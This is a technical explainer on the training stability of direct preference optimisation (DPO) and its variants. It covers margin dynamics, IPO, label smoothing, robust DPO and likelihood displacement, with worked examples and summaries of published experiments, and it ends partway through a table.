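# Training stability of direct preference optimisation losses

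## What a preference loss trains and what stability means

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model judged better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgements, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO needs only a fixed dataset and one loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce.

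Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was slow to catch on. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts that it came out in May 2023, but practitioners first had to find the right data and surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, trained with DPO, followed in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B later used it too. Reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in comparisons, but developers of leading models still use DPO and its variants extensively because they are simple to run. Most of the many variants make a small change to the loss, and the papers introducing them often present the change as a gain in stability.

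### Log-probabilities, log-ratios and the margin

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each term is zero or negative, so the sum falls as the response gets longer, and a value like −200 is common for a few paragraphs of text.

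A response's log-probability mostly reflects its length and wording, so DPO measures how much that log-probability has changed relative to a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that wrote the answers in the dataset. When that model is unavailable, they first create a starting model by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which is training that only raises the log-probability of the responses it is given.

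The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. It starts at zero and becomes positive if training has made the response more likely. The preferred answer is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. The margin, m, is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response.

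Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −200 and the rejected response −150. After some training, the policy gives them −210 and −190.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −200 | −150 | −50 |
| Log-probability, trained model | −210 | −190 | −20 |
| Log-ratio | −10 | −40 | 30 (the margin) |
| Log-ratio × β, with β = 0.1 | −1 | −4 | 3 |

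The last row needs β, and β comes from the derivation of the loss.

### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF: get high reward without drifting far from the reference model. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, π for the trained model and π_ref for the reference model. The goal is to maximise the average, over responses that the trained model itself writes, of

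r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on that difference.

Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ). The inner denominator is nearly a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. It sums to

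Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

Dividing it by Z(x) repairs this. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between the trained model and the repaired distribution, minus log Z(x). Training cannot change Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best possible model is

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every response the model could ever write. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the reward:

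r(x, y) = β log( π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a classical model of comparisons. It puts the probability that people prefer one response to another at σ(difference of their rewards), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What is left inside the sigmoid is β times the margin. Putting the model in training in the place of the best one, and asking it to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

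loss = −log σ(βm)

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, reach the same formula by the same cancellation.

β times the log-ratio of a response is its implicit reward. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) puts it in a parallel derivation, this is a reward only up to a constant that depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the constant does no harm to the theory: two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best model. In training it has a practical consequence. If both implicit rewards in a pair rise by 5, or both sink by 5, the loss stays exactly where it was. This property is shift invariance, and it is why the chosen response can lose probability while the loss improves.

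The derivation determines the ideal model, given enough data and judgements that follow the Bradley–Terry model. It does not guarantee how the model will change during training on a finite set of pairs, each with a single label.

### The gradient, and an identity for later use

At the start of training the margin is zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or 0.693. In the example the margin has reached 30, so βm = 3 and the loss has fallen to 0.049. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability of the recorded preference has risen from 0.5 to 0.953.

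Training works by gradients. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter of the model, how fast the loss changes when that parameter changes, and each training step moves the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far. For DPO the gradient has two factors:

−β σ(−βm) × ( gradient of the chosen log-probability − gradient of the rejected log-probability )

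The bracket points towards a larger margin, and the factor in front sets how strongly the pair influences the update. The factor's magnitude is 0.05 at the start of the example and about 0.0047 at a margin of 30, so a pair that the model already orders correctly has less influence as its margin grows, but never zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

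Training software usually logs these quantities multiplied by β. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, defines "rewards/chosen", "rewards/rejected" and "rewards/margins" this way. The example would appear in the logs as −1, −4 and 3, and dividing the last value by β gives the original margin of 30.

Many variants of DPO contain a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. So does DPO itself, in disguise. Since σ(a − b) = exp a / (exp a + exp b), taking logarithms gives

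log σ(a − b) = a − log(exp a + exp b)

With the implicit rewards −1 and −4 as a and b, the right-hand side is −1 + 0.951 = −0.049, the loss with its sign reversed. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) give the general definition and gradient of log-sum-exp in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*. The gradient with respect to the inputs is a set of positive weights that sum to one, where each weight is that input's share of the sum of exponentials. Here the weights are 0.953 for the chosen response and 0.047 for the rejected one. The DPO loss is the log-sum-exp minus a, so its gradient subtracts 1 from the chosen response's weight. The resulting gradients are −0.047 for the chosen response and +0.047 for the rejected one, which are equal and opposite, as shift invariance requires.

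### What "stable" can mean

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, claim three kinds of stability for their proposed loss, MMPO. They compute a log-sum-exp with a library routine for "numerical stability", they rescale rewards within each batch because this "stabilizes training", and they report that MMPO is "more stable" than DPO when β varies. These claims concern arithmetic, the course of a training run, and the effect of changing the settings, respectively. A loss can have any one of these properties without the other two.

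Numerical stability is the easiest kind to deal with. Computers store numbers in a limited range, and exponentials leave that range quickly. Blanchard and colleagues report that exp(x) overflows once x passes about 11 in the half-precision format fp16, and about 88.7 in bfloat16 and single precision. Large negative inputs also cause failures. In single precision, a naive log-sum-exp of the raw log-probabilities −200 and −150 rounds both exponentials to zero, then takes the logarithm of zero and returns minus infinity. The standard fix is to subtract the largest input before exponentiating and add it back at the end, which gives the correct answer of −150. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this shifted formula is about as accurate as the plain one when the plain one works. The problem rarely arises in DPO, since the code that Rafailov and colleagues published calls a ready-made log-sigmoid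 function. The shift changes no mathematical value or exact gradient, so it cannot make a run converge that would otherwise diverge, and numerical stability is not evidence of any other kind of stability.

Most people care about whether the scores settle during training. A score is the number a loss gives a response before comparing it with others, which for DPO is the implicit reward. Scores settle if they approach finite values and stay near them as training continues. Under some losses they do, and under others they keep growing or sinking for as long as training lasts. A single measurement can't show whether they have settled, because the margin of 30 in the example could be final or could still be on its way to 300. Both the margin and the individual scores need to be checked, since shift invariance allows the difference between two scores to stay constant while both sink. *MaPPO* (2025),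 which adds prior knowledge about rewards to the loss, includes such a fall in the likelihood of both responses among the "instability issues" it describes.

DPO's reputation for stability comes from a comparison with RLHF. In their abstract, Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight" and describe the RLHF procedure as "often unstable". They attribute the instability in RLHF to a normalising term, because the gradients in reinforcement learning can be very noisy without a good estimate of it. DPO does not need that estimate, which is an advantage over reinforcement learning, but this does not establish whether DPO's margins ever stop growing or how stable DPO is compared with other preference losses.

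Stability can also mean how little a method's results depend on its settings, which is tested with repeated runs. Najafi and Fyshe trained each model for five epochs (passes through the data) at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, and counted a method as stable if its runs stayed close together on a plot of win rate against general ability. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes weighting the tokens of a response differently, reports a finer sweep, from β = 0.2 down to 0.002 at a learning rate of 0.00001. Standard DPO did best near 0.02 and deteriorated sharply at lower values, while the token-weighted version kept improving.

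Sweeps over β are hard to interpret because β affects both the optimum and the size of the gradient. Lambert describes β as explicitly setting the KL divergence from the reference model, because DPO steps towards the exact optimum for that β. This is right about the optimum, but a run of finite length may not reach it, as Kruzhilov (2026) showed in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. The gradient with respect to the margin is proportional to β and is exactly −β/2 at the start of training. Lowering β therefore weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model but, with plain gradient descent, also shrinks every step. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, as the usual reading of β predicts, but at still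 smaller values the model barely left its starting point. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, found a similar trade-off in theoretical error bounds for a much simpler class of models, where a larger β increases the loss in reward but speeds up convergence.

This probably does not contradict the *GAW-PO* sweep, where a small β did damage by letting the model move too aggressively. In Kruzhilov's runs, the model also moved farther as β fell from 0.01 to 0.002. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient before each step, which partly offsets the shrinking of the steps until β is very small. A claim that a loss is robust to β means little without the learning rate and optimiser used.

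The loss curve doesn't help resolve this, because the DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. For example, the loss is 0.049 both for a margin of 30 at β = 0.1 and for a margin of 300 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov found this in real runs, where the loss curves were nearly identical but the KL divergences differed several-fold.

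## Choosing how the loss responds to the margin

A loss's formula is a better guide to where margins are heading than its curve. The weighting function w(m) is the negative derivative of the loss for one pair with respect to its margin m. Training pushes that pair's margin up where w is positive and down where it is negative. The first thing to check in any preference loss is whether w crosses from positive to negative as the margin grows. If it does, the margin at the crossing is a finite target, because the push there is zero and training returns to it from either side. If w is positive everywhere, training keeps pushing the margin up, however large it gets.

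Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, turn this check into equations that predict the margin over time. They treat one pair in isolation, replace separate training steps with continuous time t, and absorb the learning rate into the unit of time. The margin then obeys dm/dt = w(m).

### DPO has no finite target

For DPO, w is the factor in front of the gradient, with its sign reversed:

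w(m) = βσ(−βm) = β / (1 + exp(βm))

If the margin m follows gradient flow on the logistic loss −log σ(βm), then dm/dt = β/(1 + exp(βm)), which is positive at every margin. Substituting u = exp(βm) gives du/dt = β²u/(1 + u), which integrates to u + log u = β²t + C, where C = 1 if the margin starts at zero. Once u is large, log u is small compared with u, so the margin is approximately (1/β) log(β²t).

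Growth of this kind slows but never stops. With β = 0.1, the margin takes about 2,200 units of time to reach 30, 41,000 to reach 60 and 810,000 to reach 90. In a real run, where the learning rate usually falls towards zero at the end, one could easily mistake such slow growth for convergence.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) had reached the same conclusion in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* without following the course of training. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preference probability is 1, which requires an infinite difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model. The best model weights each response by exp(r/β), and an infinite difference divided by any β is still infinite. The rejected response therefore gets a probability of zero however large β is, and the penalty for leaving the reference model has no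 effect.

Preference datasets often show unanimous agreement where people actually disagree. If 80% of people prefer a response and the dataset holds three judgements of the pair, all three agree slightly more than half the time. With one judgement per pair, the data can't show any disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO lacks that protection, though stopping training early still helps.

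Conflicting judgements give DPO a finite target margin. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) write the loss for this case with the two possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, p and 1 − p. The push on the margin m becomes β(p − σ(βm)), which is zero when the model's predicted preference equals p. For p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the target margin is 13.9.

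### IPO sets the target in advance

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. Their general objective is to maximise the average of some increasing function of the preference probability q, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Choosing log(q/(1 − q)) as the function gives the objective of RLHF and DPO, but this function goes to infinity as q approaches 1. IPO uses q itself, which can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some influence.

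The resulting loss uses each comparison twice. In the recorded order, it compares the margin with 1/τ, and in the reverse order with 0. The average of the two squared errors is, up to a constant,

loss = (m − 1/(2τ))²

The push is proportional to 1/(2τ) − m, a straight line that crosses zero at 1/(2τ). Xu and colleagues multiply the loss by τ², which changes the speed but not the target, and get w(m) = τ − 2τ²m. Starting from zero, the margin is then

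m(t) = (1/(2τ)) (1 − exp(−2τ²t))

With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and the remaining distance halves every 35 units of time.

IPO and DPO give different results when there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and judges always prefer the first. IPO's best model gives the first answer a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1, whereas DPO's best model gives it a probability of 1 at any τ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test a language model, but they ran both losses on a toy problem with three answers, a, b and c, where the data ranked a above b and b above c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on a at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as τ increased.

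IPO's target concerns only the margin. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near its reference value but does not constrain either probability individually.

It is also easy to set the IPO target too high by accident in Hugging Face's library. There, the beta parameter plays the role of τ for IPO, and the IPO option averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, while the DPO option sums them. A beta of 0.1 therefore sets a target of 5 per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, that is a margin of 1,000 in the summed units used above, which is hardly a restraint.

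### Label smoothing adds a target to DPO

Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed it for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. The loss mixes the DPO loss for the recorded order with the DPO loss for the opposite order:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(βm) − ε log σ(−βm)

The DPO code published by PyTorch contains exactly these two terms, and setting ε to zero gives ordinary DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed that smoothing subtracts a constant from DPO's push:

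w(m) = β( σ(−βm) − ε )

The push is zero when σ(−βm) = ε, which puts the target at

m* = (1/β) log( (1 − ε)/ε )

| ε | Target margin, β = 0.1 | Target × β | Predicted preference at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.0 | 4.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 29.4 | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 22.0 | 2.20 | 0.90 |

The third column does not depend on β. If the formula holds, "rewards/margins" in the training logs should level off near the value in this column.

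The pull back towards this target is weak. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the upward push starts at 0.045, but the downward push never exceeds βε = 0.005, however far the margin overshoots. If training on other pairs carries a margin well past the target, it will return slowly.

Real labelling errors act like smoothing. *ROPO* (2024) cites reports of 20–40% noise in preference data, from both human and model annotators. If a fraction η of the labels are flipped at random, averaging the push over correct and flipped labels gives DPO a target of (1/β) log((1 − η)/η) and moves IPO's target to (1 − 2η)/(2τ). Adding smoothing to noisy labels lowers the targets further, because the combined error rate is ε + η − 2εη. With 20% noise and β = 0.1, adding ε = 0.05 only lowers DPO's target from 13.9 to 12.1. With 40% noise, adding ε = 0.4 leaves the model almost nothing to learn, because the target falls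 from 4.1 to 0.8.

This averaging assumes that the model can't distinguish flipped labels from correct ones. A large model that sees the same pairs for several epochs may memorise individual labels, and then each pair's margin has no finite target, as if its label were certain.

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a different correction, robust DPO, which also takes an ε and has the opposite effect on the margin. It adds a constant to DPO's push instead of subtracting one:

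w(m) = β( σ(−βm) + ε/(1 − 2ε) )

For a single pair this never falls below βε/(1 − 2ε), so the margin eventually grows in proportion to time, much faster than under DPO. If labels really are flipped at rate ε, the extra push cancels the noise on average, leaving DPO's behaviour on clean data, which has no finite target either. "Robust" here describes the quality of the final model under noisy labels, not whether the margins settle.

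### Capped pushes and offsets

IPO's push grows with the distance from the target, so a few badly ordered pairs can dominate a batch. At τ = 0.1, a pair with a margin of −50 gets eleven times the push of a pair at zero. DPO's push never exceeds β. The Huber loss has a finite target and also caps the push. It is quadratic within a distance δ of the target m*, (m* − m)²/(2δ), and linear farther away, |m* − m| − δ/2. The push is (m* − m)/δ, limited to between −1 and 1. Xu and colleagues call their version TPO-H.

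The Hugging Face library also offers a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βm). Its gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude β until the margin reaches 1/β, and is zero after that. The loss therefore stops increasing a pair's margin at 1/β, but it doesn't reduce larger margins, so 1/β is not a target. Updates from other pairs can still raise the margin further.

With a fixed offset k inside the sigmoid, as in −log σ(βm − k), the push is βσ(k − βm), which is DPO's curve moved to the right by k/β. The push is still positive at every margin, so the offset isn't a target, and if anything it makes margins larger. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) varies the offset with the strength of the preference, since some chosen responses are only slightly better than the rejected ones and others are much better. That changes how hard training pushes each pair,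 but not whether it stops. The term "target reward margin", which PyTorch uses for the offset in its code for SimPO (a loss with length-normalised scores and no reference model), can therefore mislead.

The next table compares the push at three margins, with β = τ = 0.1. Multiplying a loss by a constant rescales a whole row, so only the signs and the changes along a row matter.

| Loss | m = 0 | m = 30 | m = 300 | Finite target |
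|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.0047 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | none |
| DPO with offset k = 1 | 0.073 | 0.012 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | none |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 0.0056 | none |
| Hinge | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | none (push stops at 10) |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 0.045 | −0.0003 | −0.005 | 29.4 |
| IPO | 0.1 | −0.5 | −5.9 | 5 |
| Huber, m* = 30, δ = 10 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 30 |

### What happens in real training runs

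Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on language models. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B on 500 competition mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They set β = 0.1 for DPO and τ = 0.1 for IPO, and used the AdamW optimiser with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. DPO's margin reached 1540 by step 2000, though an appendix lists the same value under step 3000. IPO's margin oscillated near its target of 5. The same difference appeared in six more models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral and DeepSeek families, where DPO's margins ended between 204 and 629 and IPO's between 0.5 and 7.2.

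The evidence is strong that IPO keeps margins small, but weaker that it brings them to 1/(2τ). When Xu and colleagues varied τ, they measured margins of 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9 against predicted targets of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5, an average error of 33%.

They then flipped some of the labels. Their formula for DPO's margin under noise needed a correction, so they replaced β with β/4.4. They fitted this coefficient on the run without noise and kept it for the runs with flipped labels.

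| Flipped labels | DPO margin measured | Formula with β = 0.1 | Formula with β/4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1041 | no limit | no limit |
| 5% | 114 | 29 | 130 |
| 10% | 97 | 22 | 97 |
| 20% | 64 | 14 | 61 |

One fitted number accounts for three measurements fairly well. The drop from 1041 to 114 is not conclusive on its own, because DPO's margin varies widely between runs. Four random seeds without noise gave margins of 785, 2219, 152 and 348 at step 1000, and the lowest is not far above 114. IPO's margin varied much less, ending between 4.9 and 7.1 in its four runs. Other datasets give stronger evidence that noise reduces DPO's margin. With 10% of labels flipped, it fell from 465 to 44 on a larger set of competition problems, from 257 to 41 on school mathematics and from 160 to 46 on programming tasks.

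The evidence for logarithmic growth is weaker. The predicted curve explained 85% of the variance in DPO's margin, but other curves with slowing growth could also fit. In runs with 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt, a logarithm fitted better than a straight line in two cases and worse in the third, but each run had only six measurements.

The margins are also far too large for the one-pair equation to explain. At m = 1540 and β = 0.1, DPO's push on a pair is about 10⁻⁶⁸, so a pair cannot have reached that margin through its own push. Most of the growth must have come from updates on other pairs with smaller margins, which affect this pair because all pairs share the same parameters. AdamW's rescaling of the gradient probably contributed too. Xu and colleagues argue that this rescaling changes the speed of an isolated pair's margin but never the sign of its push. If so, the check for a finite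 target still holds under AdamW, but the predicted rate does not. The influence of other pairs is harder to dismiss, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it can move the target itself.

The formula did much worse in a direct test of label smoothing. The test used SimPO with smoothing added, called TPO-S, to train an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 60,000 pairs for 5,000 steps with one seed.

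| ε | Target by formula, β = 0.1 | Final margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 1605 | 35 |
| 0.03 | 35 | 1264 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 832 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 455 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 341 | 25 |

Xu and colleagues put the ratio at 25 to 35 and attribute it to a smaller effective β on a larger dataset. But in their earlier experiments the fitted coefficient rose from β/4.4 with 500 examples to β/1.9 at full scale, so a larger dataset should have brought the margins closer to the formula.

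A mismatch of units may explain part of the gap. SimPO's scores are averages per token, so the formula's 29 is a difference per token. The reported margins are more likely sums over whole responses, because a difference of 832 per token would imply token probabilities around e⁻⁸³². If those responses were a few hundred tokens long, 832 is only a few units per token, and the runs would have ended below their target with the margin still rising. PyTorch gives 2.0 to 2.5 as the typical range of β for SimPO. At β = 2, smoothing with ε = 0.05 would put the target about 1.5 per token above the offset, which training could plausibly reach.

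The steady fall in margin as ε rises doesn't show whether the runs approached their targets. Smoothing weakens the upward push at every margin, so a larger ε would give a smaller margin at step 5,000 even if no run had come near its target. The comparison with unsmoothed SimPO doesn't help either, because Xu and colleagues report only that its margin passed 500 and kept growing, and three of the smoothed runs also ended above 500. A better test would be to start a run with its margin above the target and see whether the margin falls.

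### Whether a bounded margin gives a better model

Xu and colleagues also compared the finished models on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions. They trained three models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The scores are percentages averaged over five seeds.

| Loss | Reference model | Finite target | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 8B |
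|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| cDPO | yes | yes | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| IPO | yes | yes | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| SimPO | no | no | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| TPO-S | no | yes | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| TPO-H | no | yes | 66.4 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |

Among the losses with a reference model, the two with a finite target scored below DPO on every model. IPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning on two of the three models. Among the losses without a reference model, smoothing helped. TPO-S beat SimPO by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points on the three models, though the 0.3-point difference could easily be noise (p = 0.36). The Huber version beat SimPO only on Ministral.

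Xu and colleagues suggest that a frozen reference model already bounds the margins, so a further limit only removes useful gradient. This seems inconsistent with their own DPO runs, where margins passed 1,000 despite a frozen reference model. A simpler explanation is that the targets were too low. IPO at τ = 0.1 stops at a margin of 5, which for DPO at β = 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of only 0.62. To match the target of smoothing with ε = 0.05, IPO would need τ = 0.017. The baselines ran at default settings, so the table doesn't show how IPO would perform with a higher target.

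The gain from smoothing SimPO is also hard to attribute to the target. TPO-S used β = 0.1 and an offset of 0.5. If the SimPO baseline ran at its usual β of 2 or more, the two losses differed in much more than ε. In the sweep over ε, the best accuracy stayed between 49% and 52% while the final margin changed almost fivefold, which suggests that margin size had little to do with model quality.

Chowdhury and colleagues had found a similar ranking under heavy noise. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, flipped 40% of the labels, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82, while robust DPO, which has no finite target, scored 0.99, as high as DPO on clean data. But the bounded losses, cDPO and IPO, were steadier. Between steps 200 and 1,000, their scores stayed between 0.82 and 0.85, while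 DPO's moved between 0.72 and 0.93. Someone who can't evaluate many checkpoints may be better off with a steadier loss, even if it scores a few points lower.

A finite target also applies equally to every pair, whether or not the reference model needed correcting. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) observe that the DPO and IPO losses depend on the trained model only through the margin, which is zero when the model equals its reference. They note that moving the margin away from zero can almost always reduce both losses, so training changes the model even on prompts where the reference was already ideal. They prove, under mild assumptions, that any loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO must do some damage on these prompts if it brings improvement on prompts where the reference fell short. Raising τ makes IPO's change smaller on both kinds of prompt.

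## Checking what happens to each response's own probability

The second check is whether a preference loss is shift invariant, meaning that adding the same constant to both log-ratios leaves it unchanged. If it is, a finite target may still stabilise the margin, but nothing in the loss controls how probable either response becomes.

In the running example, DPO's loss improved while the chosen response became about 22,000 times (exp(10)) less likely than under the reference model. If both log-ratios fall by a further 50, to −60 and −90, the loss is still 0.049, but the chosen response is about 10²⁶ times less likely than under the reference model.

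IPO has the same weakness. At τ = 0.1, its loss is zero whether the chosen and rejected log-ratios are 5 and 0 or −95 and −100. Label smoothing, fixed offsets, the hinge loss and the Huber loss don't help either. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) analyse this whole family of losses and use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses while the loss improves.

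### Why both probabilities tend to fall

Shift invariance allows both log-ratios to fall together but doesn't cause them to. The loss's gradients with respect to the two log-ratios are equal in size and opposite in sign, so if training could set them independently, a margin of 30 would come from the preferred response's log-ratio rising by 15 and the rejected response's falling by 15. In a real model, the probabilities of both responses depend on the same parameters, so lowering one can also lower the other.

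The condition for this takes a few lines. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the parameters, η the learning rate and w the weighting function. One step of plain gradient descent on the pair moves the parameters by ηw(g_c − g_r). To first order, the resulting changes are

chosen log-probability: ηw ( |g_c|² − g_c·g_r )

rejected log-probability: ηw ( g_c·g_r − |g_r|² )

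margin: ηw |g_c − g_r|²

When w is positive the margin can't shrink, but the chosen response loses probability whenever

g_c·g_r > |g_c|²

For the chosen response's log-probability to fall, the gradients of the two log-probabilities must point in similar directions, and the rejected one must be longer. If the chosen and rejected gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, their inner product is 1.6. With ηw = 1, the chosen log-probability then changes by −0.6, the rejected one by −2.4, and the margin grows by 1.8. AdamW rescales the gradient, so the condition is only a guide for most real runs.

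The rejected response's gradient is often longer than the chosen response's. A language model computes a raw number, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of that token, and has a length of up to 1.4 when the token is very unlikely. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses shortens their gradients, and DPO lengthens the gradients of the rejected responses by making those responses improbable. The condition therefore becomes easier to meet as training goes on. Longer responses also contribute more terms to the sum.

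Text that the two responses share also matters, but only after the point where they first differ. If both begin with the same sentence, its log-probability cancels out of the margin exactly. After the first difference, the contexts differ, so the log-probabilities of a word that appears in both responses no longer cancel, and lowering the word's probability in one response usually lowers it in the other.

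Updates on other pairs can have the same effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates a formula by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland for how a training step on prompt x changes the log-probabilities at another prompt x′. To first order, the change is −ηAKG, where η is the learning rate, G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at x, K measures how similarly the parameters affect the logits at the two prompts, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Razin and colleagues prove that adding pairs to the training data can further lower the probability of a chosen response, even when the preferences in those pairs have little in common with the preference in its own pair.

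### The squeezing effect

Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the two responses lose must go to other responses. The softmax function strongly influences where it goes. When training pushes a token down with a step of size 1 on the logits, it subtracts one minus that token's probability from the token's logit and raises each other token's logit by that other token's own probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest boost. The table shows the effect of one such step on four tokens.

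| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down A, which was likely, raises the probability of all the others. Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, frees less than one percentage point, yet A gains ten points, almost all of them from B and C. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis that includes the work with Sutherland, calls this second outcome the squeezing effect and attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent.

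The effect can occur without a language model. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) repeated Ren and Sutherland's demonstration with a linear classifier of 50 or 1,000 classes, using a negative learning rate to imitate the downward push on a rejected response. Reducing the probability of an improbable class moved probability towards the class that was already most likely.

DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If both responses were single tokens and training could adjust each logit freely, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel exactly, so the chosen logit would rise, the rejected one would fall, and no other would move. Squeezing becomes a problem after the responses diverge, because the later tokens of the rejected response occur in contexts that the chosen response never reaches, where no upward push balances the downward one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*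 (2025) traces squeezing in vision-language models to "easy" rejected responses, to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected response's part of the gradient can remain large.

Mouiche and Bahi measured how log-probabilities changed when Pythia-410M, a small language model, was trained with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The log-probability fell by 11.9 for chosen responses and by 26.4 for rejected ones, while it rose by 5.9 for the most likely tokens. It fell by 27.6 for unrelated responses, more than for the rejected responses that training was meant to suppress.

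### Where likelihood displacement leads

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could find. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, fine-tuned the model for one epoch to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. Displacement still occurred, so it does not require limited model capacity, long responses or training on many examples, which earlier work had proposed as causes. The table gives the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

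| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
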